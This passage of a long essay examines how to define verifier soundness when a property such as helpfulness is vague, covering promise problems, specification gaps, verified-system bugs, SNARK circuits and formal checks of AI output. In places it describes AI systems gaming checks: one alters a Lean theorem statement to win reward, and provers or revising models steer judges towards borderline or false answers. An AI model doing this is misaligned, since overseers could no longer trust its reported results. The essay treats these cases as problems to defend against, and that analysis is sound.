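If every step were right, L would contain either all the versions or none. The philosopher Peter Unger accepted a conclusion of this kind and held that words such as "heap" apply to nothing. If "helpful" applies to nothing, L is empty, and only a verifier that accepts nothing is sound. Most philosophers think the argument contains a mistake, but they disagree about what it is, and their answers lead to different definitions of soundness.

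The accepted set A(V) is exact whichever diagnosis is right. For simplicity, suppose V accepts exactly the versions with at least t words. How large must t be for V to be sound?

### A sharp boundary that nobody can find

Epistemicists, of whom Timothy Williamson is the best known, hold that vagueness is a kind of ignorance. On their view there is a number k such that eₖ is helpful and eₖ₋₁ is not, so one step of the sorites argument is false, but nobody can discover which. L is then a precise set, so the ordinary definition of soundness needs no change. V is sound for this series exactly when t ≥ k.

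Williamson also explains why we can't know k. Our knowledge of where a vague word applies is inexact, so it requires a margin for error. We can know that a version is helpful only if versions that differ very slightly from it are helpful too. If someone knows that V is sound and that V accepts eₜ, they know that eₜ is helpful, so eₜ₋₁ must be helpful too. But V rejects eₜ₋₁, because it has fewer than t words. Any verifier that someone knows to be sound on this series is therefore incomplete. A verifier with t = k would be both sound and complete, but nobody could know that it was. We may well know that V is sound if t is 900, which is far from the boundary.

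Williamson argues that speakers' overall use of a word determines its boundary, even though nobody chose it, in a way too complicated for anyone to work out. This makes it harder to keep L independent of the verifier. If a judge became so popular that people started to call "helpful" whatever it accepted, the boundary could move towards the line the judge draws. To prevent this, one would have to define L by how people used the word before the judge existed, or at some other fixed time.

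Even defenders of epistemicism grant that it is counterintuitive. In return, every statement is either true or false and logic stays as it was.

### Many acceptable boundaries

Other philosophers think that our use of "helpful" leaves some cases open, so there is no hidden boundary. Kit Fine and other supervaluationists consider every admissible way to make the word precise. Each of these sharpenings gives an exact set Lᵢ. A statement is "super-true" if it is true on every sharpening and "super-false" if it is false on every one. Borderline statements are true on some and false on others.

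Suppose the admissible sharpenings of "helpful" put the minimum length anywhere from 300 to 500 words. Every sharpening counts e₅₀₀ as helpful and e₂₉₉ as unhelpful, but they differ over e₄₀₀. Write ∩Lᵢ for the statements in every Lᵢ, and ∪Lᵢ for the statements in at least one. We can then require soundness for all the sharpenings at once,

A(V) ⊆ ∩Lᵢ,

which means that V accepts only statements that are clearly true. In the example, t must be at least 500. Or we can forbid V only from accepting statements that are false on every sharpening,

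A(V) ⊆ ∪Lᵢ,

and then t need only be 300.

The lenient condition can allow a verifier to accept statements that cannot all be true. Suppose Ana's and Ben's essays lead a competition and are so close that Ana's is the best on some sharpenings of "best" and Ben's is the best on all the others. The verifier may then accept both "Ana's essay is the best" and "Ben's essay is the best". Only one essay can be the best, so on every sharpening the verifier has accepted a false statement. It is therefore super-true that the verifier made a mistake, although neither acceptance is clearly the mistake. Supervaluationists say something similar about the sorites, where it is true that some version is the shortest helpful one, although this is not true of any particular version.

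An intermediate condition rules out such combinations by requiring A(V) ⊆ Lᵢ for at least one i, so that a single admissible standard could justify everything V accepts. Diana Raffman's theory of vagueness gives some reason to find this condition natural. She holds that there are several equally permissible places in a series to stop applying a vague word, and that speakers who stop at different ones make no mistake. A verifier could likewise use any permissible standard, as long as it used the same one throughout. For the versions of the essay, this condition is no stronger than the lenient one, because a minimum of 300 words is one of the sharpenings.

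### Truth by degrees

A third approach says that "eₙ is helpful" can be partly true. Let us give it the degree n/1000, so that e₄₀₀ is helpful to degree 0.4. To define soundness we now need a threshold θ, with

L(θ) = {x : x is true to degree at least θ}.

The verifier is sound for L(θ) if A(V) ⊆ L(θ), but the theory of degrees doesn't determine θ. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* illustrates one source of degrees with the word "tall". The degree to which a man is tall is the probability that his height exceeds a variable threshold, drawn from a bell curve centred on 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm, so a man of 185 cm is tall to degree 0.84. A sound verifier may accept heights above about 188 cm if θ = 0.95, but only those above about 192 cm if θ = 0.99. Because the degree never reaches 1, a sound verifier could accept nobody at θ = 1.

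A threshold below 1 can also fail when the verifier checks an argument one step at a time. In Jan Łukasiewicz's widely used logic of degrees, if the second part of a conditional is less true than the first, the conditional's degree is 1 minus the difference, so "If eₙ is helpful, then eₙ₋₁ is helpful" has degree 0.999. A verifier that passes any premise with degree at least 0.99 will pass every premise of the sorites argument. If it then accepts whatever follows from those premises, it accepts that the blank page is helpful, which is true to degree 0. Setting θ = 1 would stop this argument, but on our scale the verifier would also reject "eₙ is helpful" for every version except the full text.

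The degrees need a justification, and some cases may not fit on one scale. Two patches of red can differ in hue and brightness without either being redder. Likewise, there may be no definite answer to whether an accurate but dull essay is more helpful than a lively but careless one.

### Promise problems

Computer scientists have a definition, which comes from cryptography, that requires no particular answer for the cases in between. Even, Selman and Yacobi (1984), in *The Complexity of Promise Problems with Applications to Public-Key Cryptography*, studied the problem of recovering a secret message from its encrypted form and a published key. A program that recovers the message whenever the key and the encrypted message are genuine breaks the system, even if it prints garbage for all other strings. A definition that also required the right answer for meaningless strings might make an easy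 problem look hard, and an unsafe system look safe.

Goldreich's *On Promise Problems* (2005) defines a promise problem as a pair of disjoint sets, the yes-instances Y and the no-instances N. A program that solves the problem must accept every string in Y and reject every string in N, but may do anything with any other string. Goldreich argues that ordinary problems usually have this form too. For example, "Given a planar graph, decide whether …" doesn't specify what to do with a string that isn't a planar graph.

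For a proof system, completeness now covers every x in Y, and soundness covers only N:

∀x ∈ N, ∀P*: Pr[V accepts x after interacting with P*] ≤ s.

The guarantee still holds against every prover and for every clear no-case. It merely requires nothing for x outside both Y and N.

Even and colleagues describe all the solutions to a promise problem. The smallest contains just the yes-instances, and the largest contains everything except the no-instances. If we let Y be the statements that are true on every sharpening, and N those that are false on every one, then a verifier that is complete and sound in the promise sense satisfies

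∩Lᵢ ⊆ A(V) ⊆ ∪Lᵢ.

So promise soundness is the lenient condition, but we can state it without being supervaluationists. An epistemicist can put into Y and N only cases that are safely far from the hidden boundary, and someone who believes in degrees of truth can require a high degree for Y and a low one for N. Both can agree with the supervaluationist about how to classify the blank page.

In Even and colleagues' setting, honest users make sure that the promise holds, since they generate the keys and encrypt the messages. Nobody does this for the essay judge, because the prover chooses which essay to submit and may deliberately choose a borderline one.

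A larger procedure can still use such a verifier safely if the procedure's result is correct whatever the verifier does outside Y and N. Goldreich retells an example from Even and colleagues. The task is to assign true or false to each variable in a logical formula so that the whole formula is true. A helper receives two formulas and correctly identifies which one can be made true, provided that exactly one can. The procedure sets the variables one by one, each time using the helper to find which value leaves a formula that can still be made true. If both values do, the promise that exactly one formula can be made true is broken, but either answer is fine. If neither does, the procedure eventually checks its chosen values and finds that they make the formula false.

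In the logical example, either answer leaves the task fully achievable. This may not hold if we try to improve an essay in the same way, by repeatedly asking a judge to choose between two drafts. Even when the drafts are about equally helpful, each choice may lose a little. These losses add up, and a judge that picks eₙ₋₁ over eₙ a thousand times in a row ends up with a blank page.

### When a verifier may ignore small errors

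Interactive proofs of proximity relax soundness in a similar way, for a different reason. To save time, the verifier reads only a small part of a very long input, with a prover's help, so it may miss a single wrong symbol. It therefore only has to reject inputs that are far from the language, meaning that at least a stated fraction of the input would have to change to make the claim true.

Property testing uses the same idea without a prover, and Goldreich shows how to write it as a promise problem. For example, the property might be that a network is bipartite, meaning one can colour its points with two colours so that every link joins points of different colours. A network with 1,000 points and at most three links at each has at most 1,500 links. With the distance set at 10%, the tester must accept every bipartite network but only has to reject those that would need more than 150 links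 removed to become bipartite. It may accept a network with a single bad link, even though that network isn't bipartite. Freivalds' matrix test is stricter, because a matrix with one wrong entry counts as false and the client must catch it.

These systems have no vague cases. The network with one bad link is definitely not bipartite, and the tester may accept it only because it reads so little. Anyone who wants stronger protection can lower the distance and let the tester read more. Reading more would not help with a vague property, because a borderline essay stays borderline even if the judge reads all of it.

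The distance between networks is also exact, because we can count the links that differ. We have no comparable measure of how far an essay is from being helpful. Counting changed words would not work, because adding "not" to instructions for taking a medicine can make them dangerous, while rewriting every sentence may leave them just as helpful. To use "far from helpful" as the set N, we would first have to define it, which is no easier than defining "clearly unhelpful".

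### A thousand statements

Suppose there are 1,000 possible statements, of which 600 are clearly true, 250 clearly false and 150 borderline. A verifier's accepted set contains 560 of the clearly true statements, none of the clearly false ones and 90 of the borderline ones.

This verifier is sound in the promise sense, because no prover can make it accept a clearly false statement. It is not quite complete, since it fails to accept 40 clearly true ones. Of the 650 statements it accepts, 90 (about 14%) are not clearly true, so the word "sound" would mislead a reader who takes it to mean that everything the verifier accepts is true.

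The 14% figure assumes that each statement comes up equally often, but a dishonest prover can choose which statements to submit. It gains nothing from submitting the 250 clearly false ones, because the verifier rejects them all, so it can submit the 90 borderline ones as often as it likes. If it submits only those, every statement it gets accepted is borderline. This may also happen without any intention to deceive. If a judge accepts both good and borderline essays, and the borderline ones take less effort to write, then any process that minimizes the effort of producing an acceptable essay will tend to find borderline ones.

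Experiments on image classifiers give some support to this. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) generated images to fool a classifier and asked five people to label each one. All five agreed on somewhat more than 40% to 50% of the images, depending on the dataset, so many of the rest may have been unclear to people too. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) attacked a classifier trained to resist attacks, and the images pushed to its decision boundary had features of both birds and bicycles. But *Defuse* (2021) found only slightly lower agreement on images from regions that its classifiers got wrong, and generally high agreement overall.

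The obvious defence is to reject borderline statements too. The table compares the original verifier with two alternatives. One recognises and rejects exactly the borderline statements. The other can exclude them only by raising its standard for every statement, so it rejects another 80 clearly true ones (an invented figure).

| | Original verifier | Perfect filter | Higher standard |
|---|---|---|---|
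| Clearly true statements accepted, of 600 | 560 | 560 | 480 |
| Clearly false statements accepted, of 250 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Borderline statements accepted, of 150 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of accepted statements not clearly true | 13.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Share of clearly true statements accepted | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Share accepted if borderline statements count as true | 86.7% | 74.7% | 64.0% |

Both alternatives meet the strict condition A(V) ⊆ ∩Lᵢ. The only honest provers the perfect filter rejects are those with borderline statements, and whether this counts as a failure of completeness depends on the sharpening. On the most generous sharpening, where all 750 statements that aren't clearly false are true, the filter rejects a quarter of the truths. A perfect filter is also unrealistic, because the verifier would have to locate the edge of the clear cases exactly. The higher standard is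 more realistic, but its extra protection means that even some clearly good work is rejected.

### Birds and bicycles

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) tried to turn a promise of this kind into a public contest. They noted that most earlier work let an attacker make only limited changes to an image whose label was already known. They wanted to let attackers submit any image, so they needed a new way to decide when a classifier had made a mistake.

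Their answer was to count only mistakes on images that everyone finds clear. A defender submits a program that labels each image "bird" or "bicycle" or abstains. Attackers can see the program's code and training. They win if they find an image that every human labeller calls an unambiguous bird but the program labels "bicycle", or the reverse. The program may give any output for an image that the labellers find ambiguous. For the claim "this is a bird", Y is the set of unambiguous birds and N the set of unambiguous bicycles.

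To stop defenders from abstaining on everything, Brown and colleagues required a program to correctly label at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images. The contest was still much stricter about soundness than about completeness. A single confident mistake on any clear image broke a defence, but a program could abstain on up to a fifth of the ordinary images and on every image an attacker made.

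At least three labellers would examine each submission. It counted as a clear image of a bird only if all of them answered "definitely yes" when asked whether it contained a bird, answered "definitely no" for a bicycle, and were confident that no other labeller would guess the opposite. The bird also had to fill at least half the image, with no part hidden or cut off, and a toy or painting didn't count. A defender who thought an accepted image was ambiguous could appeal to a review board, which could ask more labellers or decide the matter itself. The first defence to survive 90 days would win half the prize money.

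A warm-up with three fixed attacks preceded the contest. The leaderboard in the project's repository, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, lists each program's accuracy on the 80% of images on which it was most confident. An ordinary classifier from September 2018 scored only 1.6% on one of the attacks, while an entry by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato in December 2019 scored 100% on all three. But soundness must hold against every prover, and each fixed attack is only one. Brown and colleagues had built a "defence" that stopped two of the attacks by adding random noise and hiding the classifier's confidence, without making the classifier any more reliable.

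The contest seems never to have opened. In April 2020 the organisers were checking the December entry and preparing to launch, according to a status note in the copy of the project page kept by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The code was last changed on 17 September 2020, and Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples*, a catalogue record updated in December 2025, still gives that date. The perfect scores in the warm-up therefore don't show whether any of these programs would have survived 90 days of unrestricted attacks.

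### Clear cases with unclear edges

Promise soundness replaces "false" with "clearly false", which may also be vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness gives the example of twilight, the borderline between day and night. We are just as unsure when twilight begins. Similarly, if e₂₉₉ is clearly unhelpful, it is hard to see why e₃₀₀ would not be. The sorites argument works again with "clearly unhelpful" in place of "unhelpful", and if there is no fact about where N ends, "for every x in N" has the same defect as "for every x outside L".

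Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness and disagree about whether it exists. Sceptics find it telling that ordinary speakers never talk about borderline borderline cases, according to another version of the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. Defenders reply that such phrases are confusing but meaningful. Bobzien (2013), in *Higher-Order Vagueness and Borderline Nestings*, argues that recent critics who call higher-order vagueness incoherent confuse it with a different kind of borderline case. If the defenders are right, a list of admissible sharpenings doesn't avoid the problem, because it may be vague which sharpenings are admissible.

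For soundness, though, we can choose exact sets Y′ and N′ well inside the clear cases, without knowing exactly where those cases end. In the series of essays, N′ could be the versions with at most 100 words and Y′ those with at least 800, even if the clear cases extend further. This convention makes "for every x in N′" exact. It creates no inconsistency because, as Goldreich notes, anything that solves a promise problem also solves its special cases. The rule that the bird must fill half the image is the same kind of convention. A bird that fills 49% of the image can be just as obvious, but the contest can work without including that case.

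A convention can change the question being asked. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness gives the example of settling a borderline case of "decapitate" by stipulating what the word means, which answers a different question that only sounds the same. A rule that every essay of fewer than 400 words is unhelpful would have this problem. A conservative convention avoids it by making no claim about essays of 400 words and limiting the guarantee to cases on which everyone already agrees. It still relies on one substantive claim, that everything in N′ is clearly unhelpful, which no convention can make true. If the first hundred words explained exactly what the reader wanted to know, N′ would be badly chosen, and soundness for N′ would require the verifier to reject a helpful text.

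A convention that relies on people's answers may also be less exact than it looks. If each of three labellers independently has a 30% chance of finding a borderline image unambiguous, all three will do so with probability 2.7%. The contest rules allowed an attacker up to ten submissions a day, so an attacker who submitted ten similar images would have about a 24% chance of getting at least one through. Appeals were meant to catch such cases. To define N′ exactly, one would have to fix the labellers' answers in advance or specify what they would be, and disagreement among competent raters makes it harder to treat any three as the standard.

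Conservative thresholds also mean that soundness rules out fewer false statements. Suppose that, to be safe, we count only 200 of the 250 clearly false statements in the earlier example as no-cases (the set N′). A verifier could then accept the other 50, along with the same 560 clearly true statements and 90 borderline ones, and still be sound for N′. Of its 700 accepted statements, 140 would not be clearly true (20%, up from 14%), including 50 that are clearly false.

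## What does writing a formal specification achieve?

Conservative thresholds give exact sets of clear cases and leave the rest open. Programmers usually want a definition that settles every case. They write a formal specification, which is a formula φ in a logical language, and the set of true statements becomes

L(φ) = {x : x satisfies φ}.

Let L* be the set that the people who wrote the formula had in mind. L* may be fuzzy, but L(φ) is exact, so a soundness proof can start from an arbitrary x outside it. The proof then establishes

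A(V) ⊆ L(φ).

Users want A(V) ⊆ L*, which follows from soundness if L(φ) ⊆ L*. The soundness proof doesn't support that second inclusion, because L* doesn't appear in the proof. The difference between L(φ) and L* is the specification gap. A sound verifier may accept bad work if L(φ) contains statements outside L*, and it must reject some good work if L(φ) leaves out part of L*.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

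Suppose a programmer wants to check a program that sorts lists of numbers. A statement is a pair of lists, such as ([3, 1, 2], [1, 2, 3]), meaning that the second list is the sorted version of the first. The programmer's specification is "the output is in order", that is, each number is at least as large as the one before it. The pair ([3, 1, 2], [ ]) satisfies this, since an empty list has no numbers out of order. So a program that always returns the empty list meets the specification, as does one that always returns [7].

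The specification has to refer to the input. Requiring the output to contain the same values as the input excludes both programs, but a program could still turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3]. The usual specification requires each value to occur as often in the output as in the input. Exactly one output then qualifies for each input, and it is the one the programmer wanted.

Even this specification can be incomplete if the list contains records instead of numbers. Suppose a teacher sorts an alphabetical class list by age. The teacher may expect pupils of the same age to stay in alphabetical order, but the specification allows any order among them. Whether a program that shuffles them is wrong depends on what the teacher wanted, which the formula doesn't include.

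We can prove that L(φ) = L* for properties of numbers, because mathematics defines both sets, but not for helpfulness, because L* has no definition. We can still look for statements that satisfy φ but are clearly unhelpful. Finding one is enough to show that φ is too weak, because a specification must at least exclude the clear no-cases (the set N of the promise problem).

A better verifier doesn't close the gap between L(φ) and L*. If V is complete for L(φ), then for every statement in L(φ) but outside L*, some prover can get V to accept it. One such statement is the pair ([3, 1, 2], [ ]), which an incomplete verifier might happen to reject. This matters most when the prover looks for the output that passes with the least work, since returning an empty list takes less work than sorting.

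### Bugs in verified systems

Specifications for real software are much longer than this one, and experts review them. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three distributed systems with published machine-checked proofs of correctness. A distributed system runs on several computers that must keep their copies of data consistent, even if a computer crashes or the network loses messages. The researchers read the code and the specifications, deliberately disrupted the network and the file system, and checked whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others.

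The team found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications. None were in the protocols the computers use to coordinate, although the team spent more than eight months on a search that specifically included protocol bugs. Comparable systems without proofs had many protocol bugs, so the proofs had worked for the part they covered. The sample is small, and the three systems were research prototypes.

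One of the specification bugs resembles the sorting example. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, so a server that receives two copies of "add one" must add one only once. IronFleet's code did this, but its specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to turn this off, and the altered program still passed verification.

IronFleet's developers agreed with Fonseca and colleagues about the facts, including L(φ), but didn't think this was a bug, so the disagreement was about L*. They had set out to prove linearizability, a consistency property that, as they understood it, doesn't cover duplicates, and they already knew that the specification left duplicates out. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. Fonseca's group still counted it as a bug because applications generally expect such a server to handle duplicates.

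The other specification bug was a slip in a test program for Chapar. The program should have checked that anyone who can see the message "Uploaded" can also see the photo. Instead, it checked for the message again, at a point it reached only if the message was there, so the check could never fail.

The shim-layer bugs came from false assumptions about the environment the verified code ran in. For example, Verdi's server was written to expect a client's whole request from a single call to the operating system, and it crashed when the call returned only part of one. A correctness proof for such a system has the form "if the network and the operating system behave as modelled, the program meets its specification". If they behave differently, the proof is still valid but doesn't apply to the real system, just as the engineer's model, which left out the lead pipes, didn't apply to the real water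 supply.

A bug in IronFleet's tools broke even the first inclusion, A(V) ⊆ L(φ). When the underlying prover crashed, the tools could report any program as verified, including programs that asserted something false.

Fonseca and colleagues suggest testing a specification by disabling random pieces of the program's code and running the verification again. If the program still passes, the specification doesn't require whatever the disabled code did. On three IronFleet functions, their tool needed an average of 377, 18 and 8,015 attempts respectively to produce changes that disabled the handling of duplicates and still passed. This method can't find a requirement that nobody thought of, because there is no code for it to disable.

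### Equations that allow too much

Cryptographers have collected many specification gaps in systems built on succinct arguments called SNARKs. SNARKs are short proofs that anyone can check quickly, often without learning the prover's private data, and many blockchain projects use them. The developer writes the claim as an arithmetic circuit, which is in effect a system of equations. The prover shows that they know values that satisfy all the equations, so the circuit is the specification.

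The arithmetic wraps around at a large prime number p. To see why this matters, let p be only 101, and suppose a circuit for withdrawals contains just the equation

new balance = old balance − amount.

A customer with 10 coins withdraws 30. The new balance would be −20, which equals 81 modulo 101. The customer can prove that the equation holds, and leaves with 30 coins and a balance of 81. The developer also needed further equations requiring the amount to be no larger than the old balance.

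*SoK* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024) analysed 141 vulnerabilities in SNARK systems, gathered from audit reports, public disclosures and bug trackers covering 2018 to 2024. Of these, 99 were in circuits. In 95 of the 99, the circuit was under-constrained, meaning that it allowed values it should have excluded, and in only one was it over-constrained. The most common causes were mistakes in translating the program's logic into equations (34 cases) and missing conditions on the inputs (25 cases).

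Chaliasos and colleagues classify 124 of the 141 vulnerabilities as breaking soundness, because a prover could convince the verifier of a false statement. For the circuit bugs, the statement is false according to what the developers intended. The customer with 81 coins has proved a true statement about the equations, so the proof system is still sound for L(φ). Seventeen of the 124 were in the software that creates and checks the proofs, where the verifier may accept statements that are false even according to the equations.

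Circuits that are too lax may be reported more often than circuits that are too strict because they work for every honest user, while a strict circuit fails as soon as an honest user needs the case it excludes. But auditors look for security holes more than for inconveniences, so the public record probably exaggerates the difference. Many of the reports also included no demonstration that anyone could exploit the bug, and Chaliasos and colleagues knew of no publicly disclosed malicious attack.

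### Is it the right theorem?

Mathematicians now have AI systems write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel works correctly and accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms. A reader still has to check whether the formal statement matches the theorem they wanted.

People can review a specification for sorting once and then use it for every list. Theorems are harder because each needs its own formal translation. The kernel's soundness applies to the translation, and a false informal claim can have a provable translation. For example, the claim "if a and b are natural numbers, a − b is never negative" is false, because 2 − 3 = −1. But in Lean, subtracting one natural number from another always gives a natural number, and 2 − 3 gives 0, so the most direct translation of the claim is true and easy to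 prove. A translation can also be trivially true because its assumptions contradict each other. For example, any claim that all even primes greater than 2 have some property is true, because there are no such primes.

If developers reward an AI system for proofs that the kernel accepts, changing the statement may be easier than proving it. The system might prove a simpler version or add an assumption. To guard against this, a person usually writes or reviews the formal statement first, then confirms that the finished proof proves exactly that statement, with no extra axioms.

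OpenAI released a collection of AI-written mathematics manuscripts in October 2026, but only some of the results came with formal proofs. For those results, the kernel checks the derivation, so readers can concentrate on the definitions and the statement. For the others, readers also have to judge the prose argument.

Some researchers think the translation step poses little threat to certification. *Position* (2026), a paper on how AI systems should solve constraint problems, argues that if a language model translates a proposal into Lean, a sound checker still makes the final decision. If a learned judge decides instead, soundness becomes only probabilistic. The paper cites a system that reached 95.08% on miniF2F, with the Lean kernel certifying every accepted step. But miniF2F is a set of competition problems that people had already stated formally, so this result is evidence about finding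 proofs, not about translating claims.

*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models translate problems stated in words into formulas for Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of conditions can all be true together. A wrong translation can still produce the expected verdict. For example, if a problem requires one number to be greater than another and the translation requires it to be smaller, both versions have solutions, so the verdict is the same. In a test set of 950 translations of 197 problems, 260 (27%) gave the same verdict as a reference translation but were not logically equivalent to it. This shows that the expected verdict is weak evidence of a correct translation, though 27% isn't a general error rate because the set left out translations that Z3 couldn't process.

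Singh and colleagues then trained a language model to recognise bad translations without seeing the reference. Given two random translations from a test set, one equivalent to the reference and one not, the model scored the equivalent one higher 96.1% of the time. That figure is an average, so a system that combines this model with Z3 has a worst-case guarantee for the logic but only an average-case measurement for the translation. The reference is itself only one person's or program's formalisation, and Singh and colleagues don't assume it captures the problem's full meaning.

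A translator may also silently correct a false claim, and the checker will then accept the corrected version. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) presents Monty, a system that turns descriptions of what a program should do into formal conditions. Its overall success rate on the main dataset was 89.7% with one language model and 75.7% with another. Monty did worse when the description was misleading or incorrect, and the paper suggests that language models are biased towards conditions that look valid.

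### Translating a policy into logic

Amazon sells a service that applies this method to company policies, such as an airline's refund rules. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) first described the system, and a later version by An, Bayless and colleagues gives fuller results.

Language models first translate the policy document into a policy model M, which consists of variables and logical rules. Experts can inspect, test and correct M. When a chatbot answers a customer's question, three language models separately translate the exchange into premises P and a conclusion C. A logic solver compares the meaning of the three translations, and by default the system continues only if they all agree. The solver then checks whether P contradicts M, because any conclusion follows from a contradiction. If there is no contradiction,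 it returns "Valid" if C follows from M and P together, and a different verdict if C contradicts them or could be either true or false.

An and colleagues illustrate this with a park that charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get a 40% discount but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half of the fee with credits, which cost $0.60 per dollar of credit and come in batches of five, but their discount is then at most 25%. A 10% tax applies to the "final expense". A chatbot tells a senior that $35.40 is not enough for a visit in the low season. Two language models judged this answer correct, but the solver found a way to pay for the visit with that amount. The fee is $37.50 less 25%, plus $10, or $38.125. The visitor covers $15 of this with credits that cost $9 and pays the remaining $23.125 in cash. The total is $32.125, or $35.34 with tax.

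This result depends on how one reads the policy. If the tax applied to the whole admission fee and seniors couldn't decline their discount, the cheapest visit would cost $35.75 and the chatbot would be right. The phrase "final expense" better fits the reading the solver used, but that reading was built into M, not derived by the solver. The proof therefore applies to the actual policy only if the reading is correct.

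Real policies contain similar ambiguities. An airline policy that An and colleagues studied offers a possible refund if a flight is delayed by at least five hours, but it is unclear whether passengers who travelled anyway can claim. Its general rule against refunds for passengers who didn't travel also conflicted with later exceptions, such as for people the airline had refused to board. Correcting the model took several person-hours. On 62 test statements, wrong approvals fell from two to none, and the share of valid answers approved rose from 25% to 45.5%. But only 18 of the 62 were statements the system should not have approved, and the people correcting the model had already used some of the test statements.

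### What "99% soundness" measures

An and colleagues report soundness above 99%. They define soundness as 1 minus the fraction of all decisions that are wrong approvals, which is not the definition that Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced. The main test used 563 question-and-answer pairs, 377 valid and 186 invalid. The system judged each pair three times, and ten of the 1,689 decisions were wrong approvals.

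| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Soundness" as An and colleagues define it | 1 − 10/1,689 | 99.4% |
| Share of decisions on bad answers that were approvals | 10/558 | 1.8% |
| Share of approvals that were wrong | 10/179 | 5.6% |
| Share of decisions on valid answers that were approvals | 169/1,131 | 14.9% |

A system that approves nothing would score 100% on the first line. The score also depends on the mix of answers in the test. If every answer were bad and the system made errors at the same rate, its soundness would be 98.2%. If someone found a bad answer that the system always approves and submitted only that answer, the score would be zero. The soundness error s of a proof system has to cover even this case.

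The measure is still useful to Amazon's customers, who run chatbots with thousands of exchanges a day and want to know how likely any given request is to end in a wrong approval. An and colleagues acknowledge that a system can score better by withholding approval, so they also report the share of valid answers that it approves. On the same test, a panel of three language models that all had to agree made 30 wrong approvals, three times as many as Amazon's system, but it approved 32.4% of the valid answers, more than twice as many. The policy models in this test were entirely machine-made, so expert correction might improve Amazon's figures.

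AWS, Amazon's cloud business, uses the word "accuracy" instead in its public descriptions of the service. Its announcement *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claims "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses, and *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the figure. Accuracy normally means the share of all decisions that are right. On the test above it was 42.4%, because the system withheld approval from so many valid answers. The advertised figure may come from other tests. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the service reports its findings but doesn't block answers, so the customer decides what to do with an answer that fails.

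An and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to testing against a dishonest prover. A language model revised each rejected answer using feedback from the system being tested, until that system approved it or ten rounds had passed. For 14 of the questions, the source document contained no answer. Amazon's system eventually approved an answer to one of these, the panel of three language models approved answers to nine, and three other methods approved answers to all 14. The revising model wasn't trying to deceive anyone, and 14 questions are few, but the large difference suggests that the logical check withstands repeated attempts much better than the judges do.

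### Rubrics

Nobody knows how to write a formula for helpfulness, but people can break it into narrower questions. In a rubric for an explanation of the tides, they might ask whether the explanation answers the pupil's question, contains no false statements, uses words that a ten-year-old knows, and mentions the Moon. A simple program can check whether it mentions the Moon. A person or a language model still has to judge the others, although "contains no false statements" is much less fuzzy than "is helpful".

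Let Lᵢ be the set of essays that meet criterion i. A rubric that requires every criterion defines the intersection of these sets. Suppose each criterion has its own judge, with soundness error at most s. An essay outside the intersection fails at least one criterion, so it passes only if the judge for that criterion errs, which has probability at most s. Adding criteria therefore doesn't increase the soundness error. It does make completeness worse, because a good essay has to satisfy every judge. If each of four judges wrongly rejects 5% of good essays, together they may reject up to 20%. This reasoning assumes that each Lᵢ is exact, which isn't true for a criterion such as "uses words that a ten-year-old knows".

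Many rubrics add up points instead, so an essay with a fatal weakness can still pass if its strengths earn enough points. If advice on a medicine needs 8 points out of 10 and graders deduct 2 for a wrong dose, dangerous advice can pass.

Rubrics have specification gaps too. An essay on the tides could meet all four criteria and still be useless because it repeats the same correct sentence fifty times. Even raters who agree as closely as the two in *When Empathy Misses the Goal* may be using a rubric with such a gap.

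### The dispute over provably safe AI

Some researchers want to use formal specifications to make powerful AI safe. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that such systems should have to come with proofs that they meet formal safety requirements. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a framework called Guaranteed Safe AI. *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) describes it as a framework in which a verifier proves that an AI system is safe according to a model of the world and a safety specification.

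The main attraction of a formal specification is that nobody would have to trust the AI that writes a program. The AI could also write a proof that the program meets the specification, and a small, trusted checker could verify the proof. A proof can cover every attack in a specified class, whereas tests cover only the attacks that someone tried. Supporters think this difference will matter more as AI systems get better at finding rare flaws. They also point out that developers can design systems to make proofs feasible, so they don't need a method for verifying arbitrary programs, which can't exist.

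Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, likes formal verification but thinks its advocates promise too much. He objects that a world model and a specification only replace the original problem with another, since someone then has to show that the world model matches reality closely enough. He would prefer to ask directly what could go wrong and why. He also says that even a language model with only a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. Proofs that treat the language model's rounded arithmetic as exact would not apply to the program that actually runs.

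In the notation of the drinking-water example, a proof shows that a plan belongs to L(M, H, p). The critics doubt that anyone can write a good enough M. Tegmark and Omohundro had suggested that DNA synthesis machines should prove each sequence safe for humans before making it. Hatfield-Dodds replies that this would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists don't even know what all the DNA in humans does. Supporters answer that they would start instead with software, cryptography and computer hardware, where engineers already have precise models.

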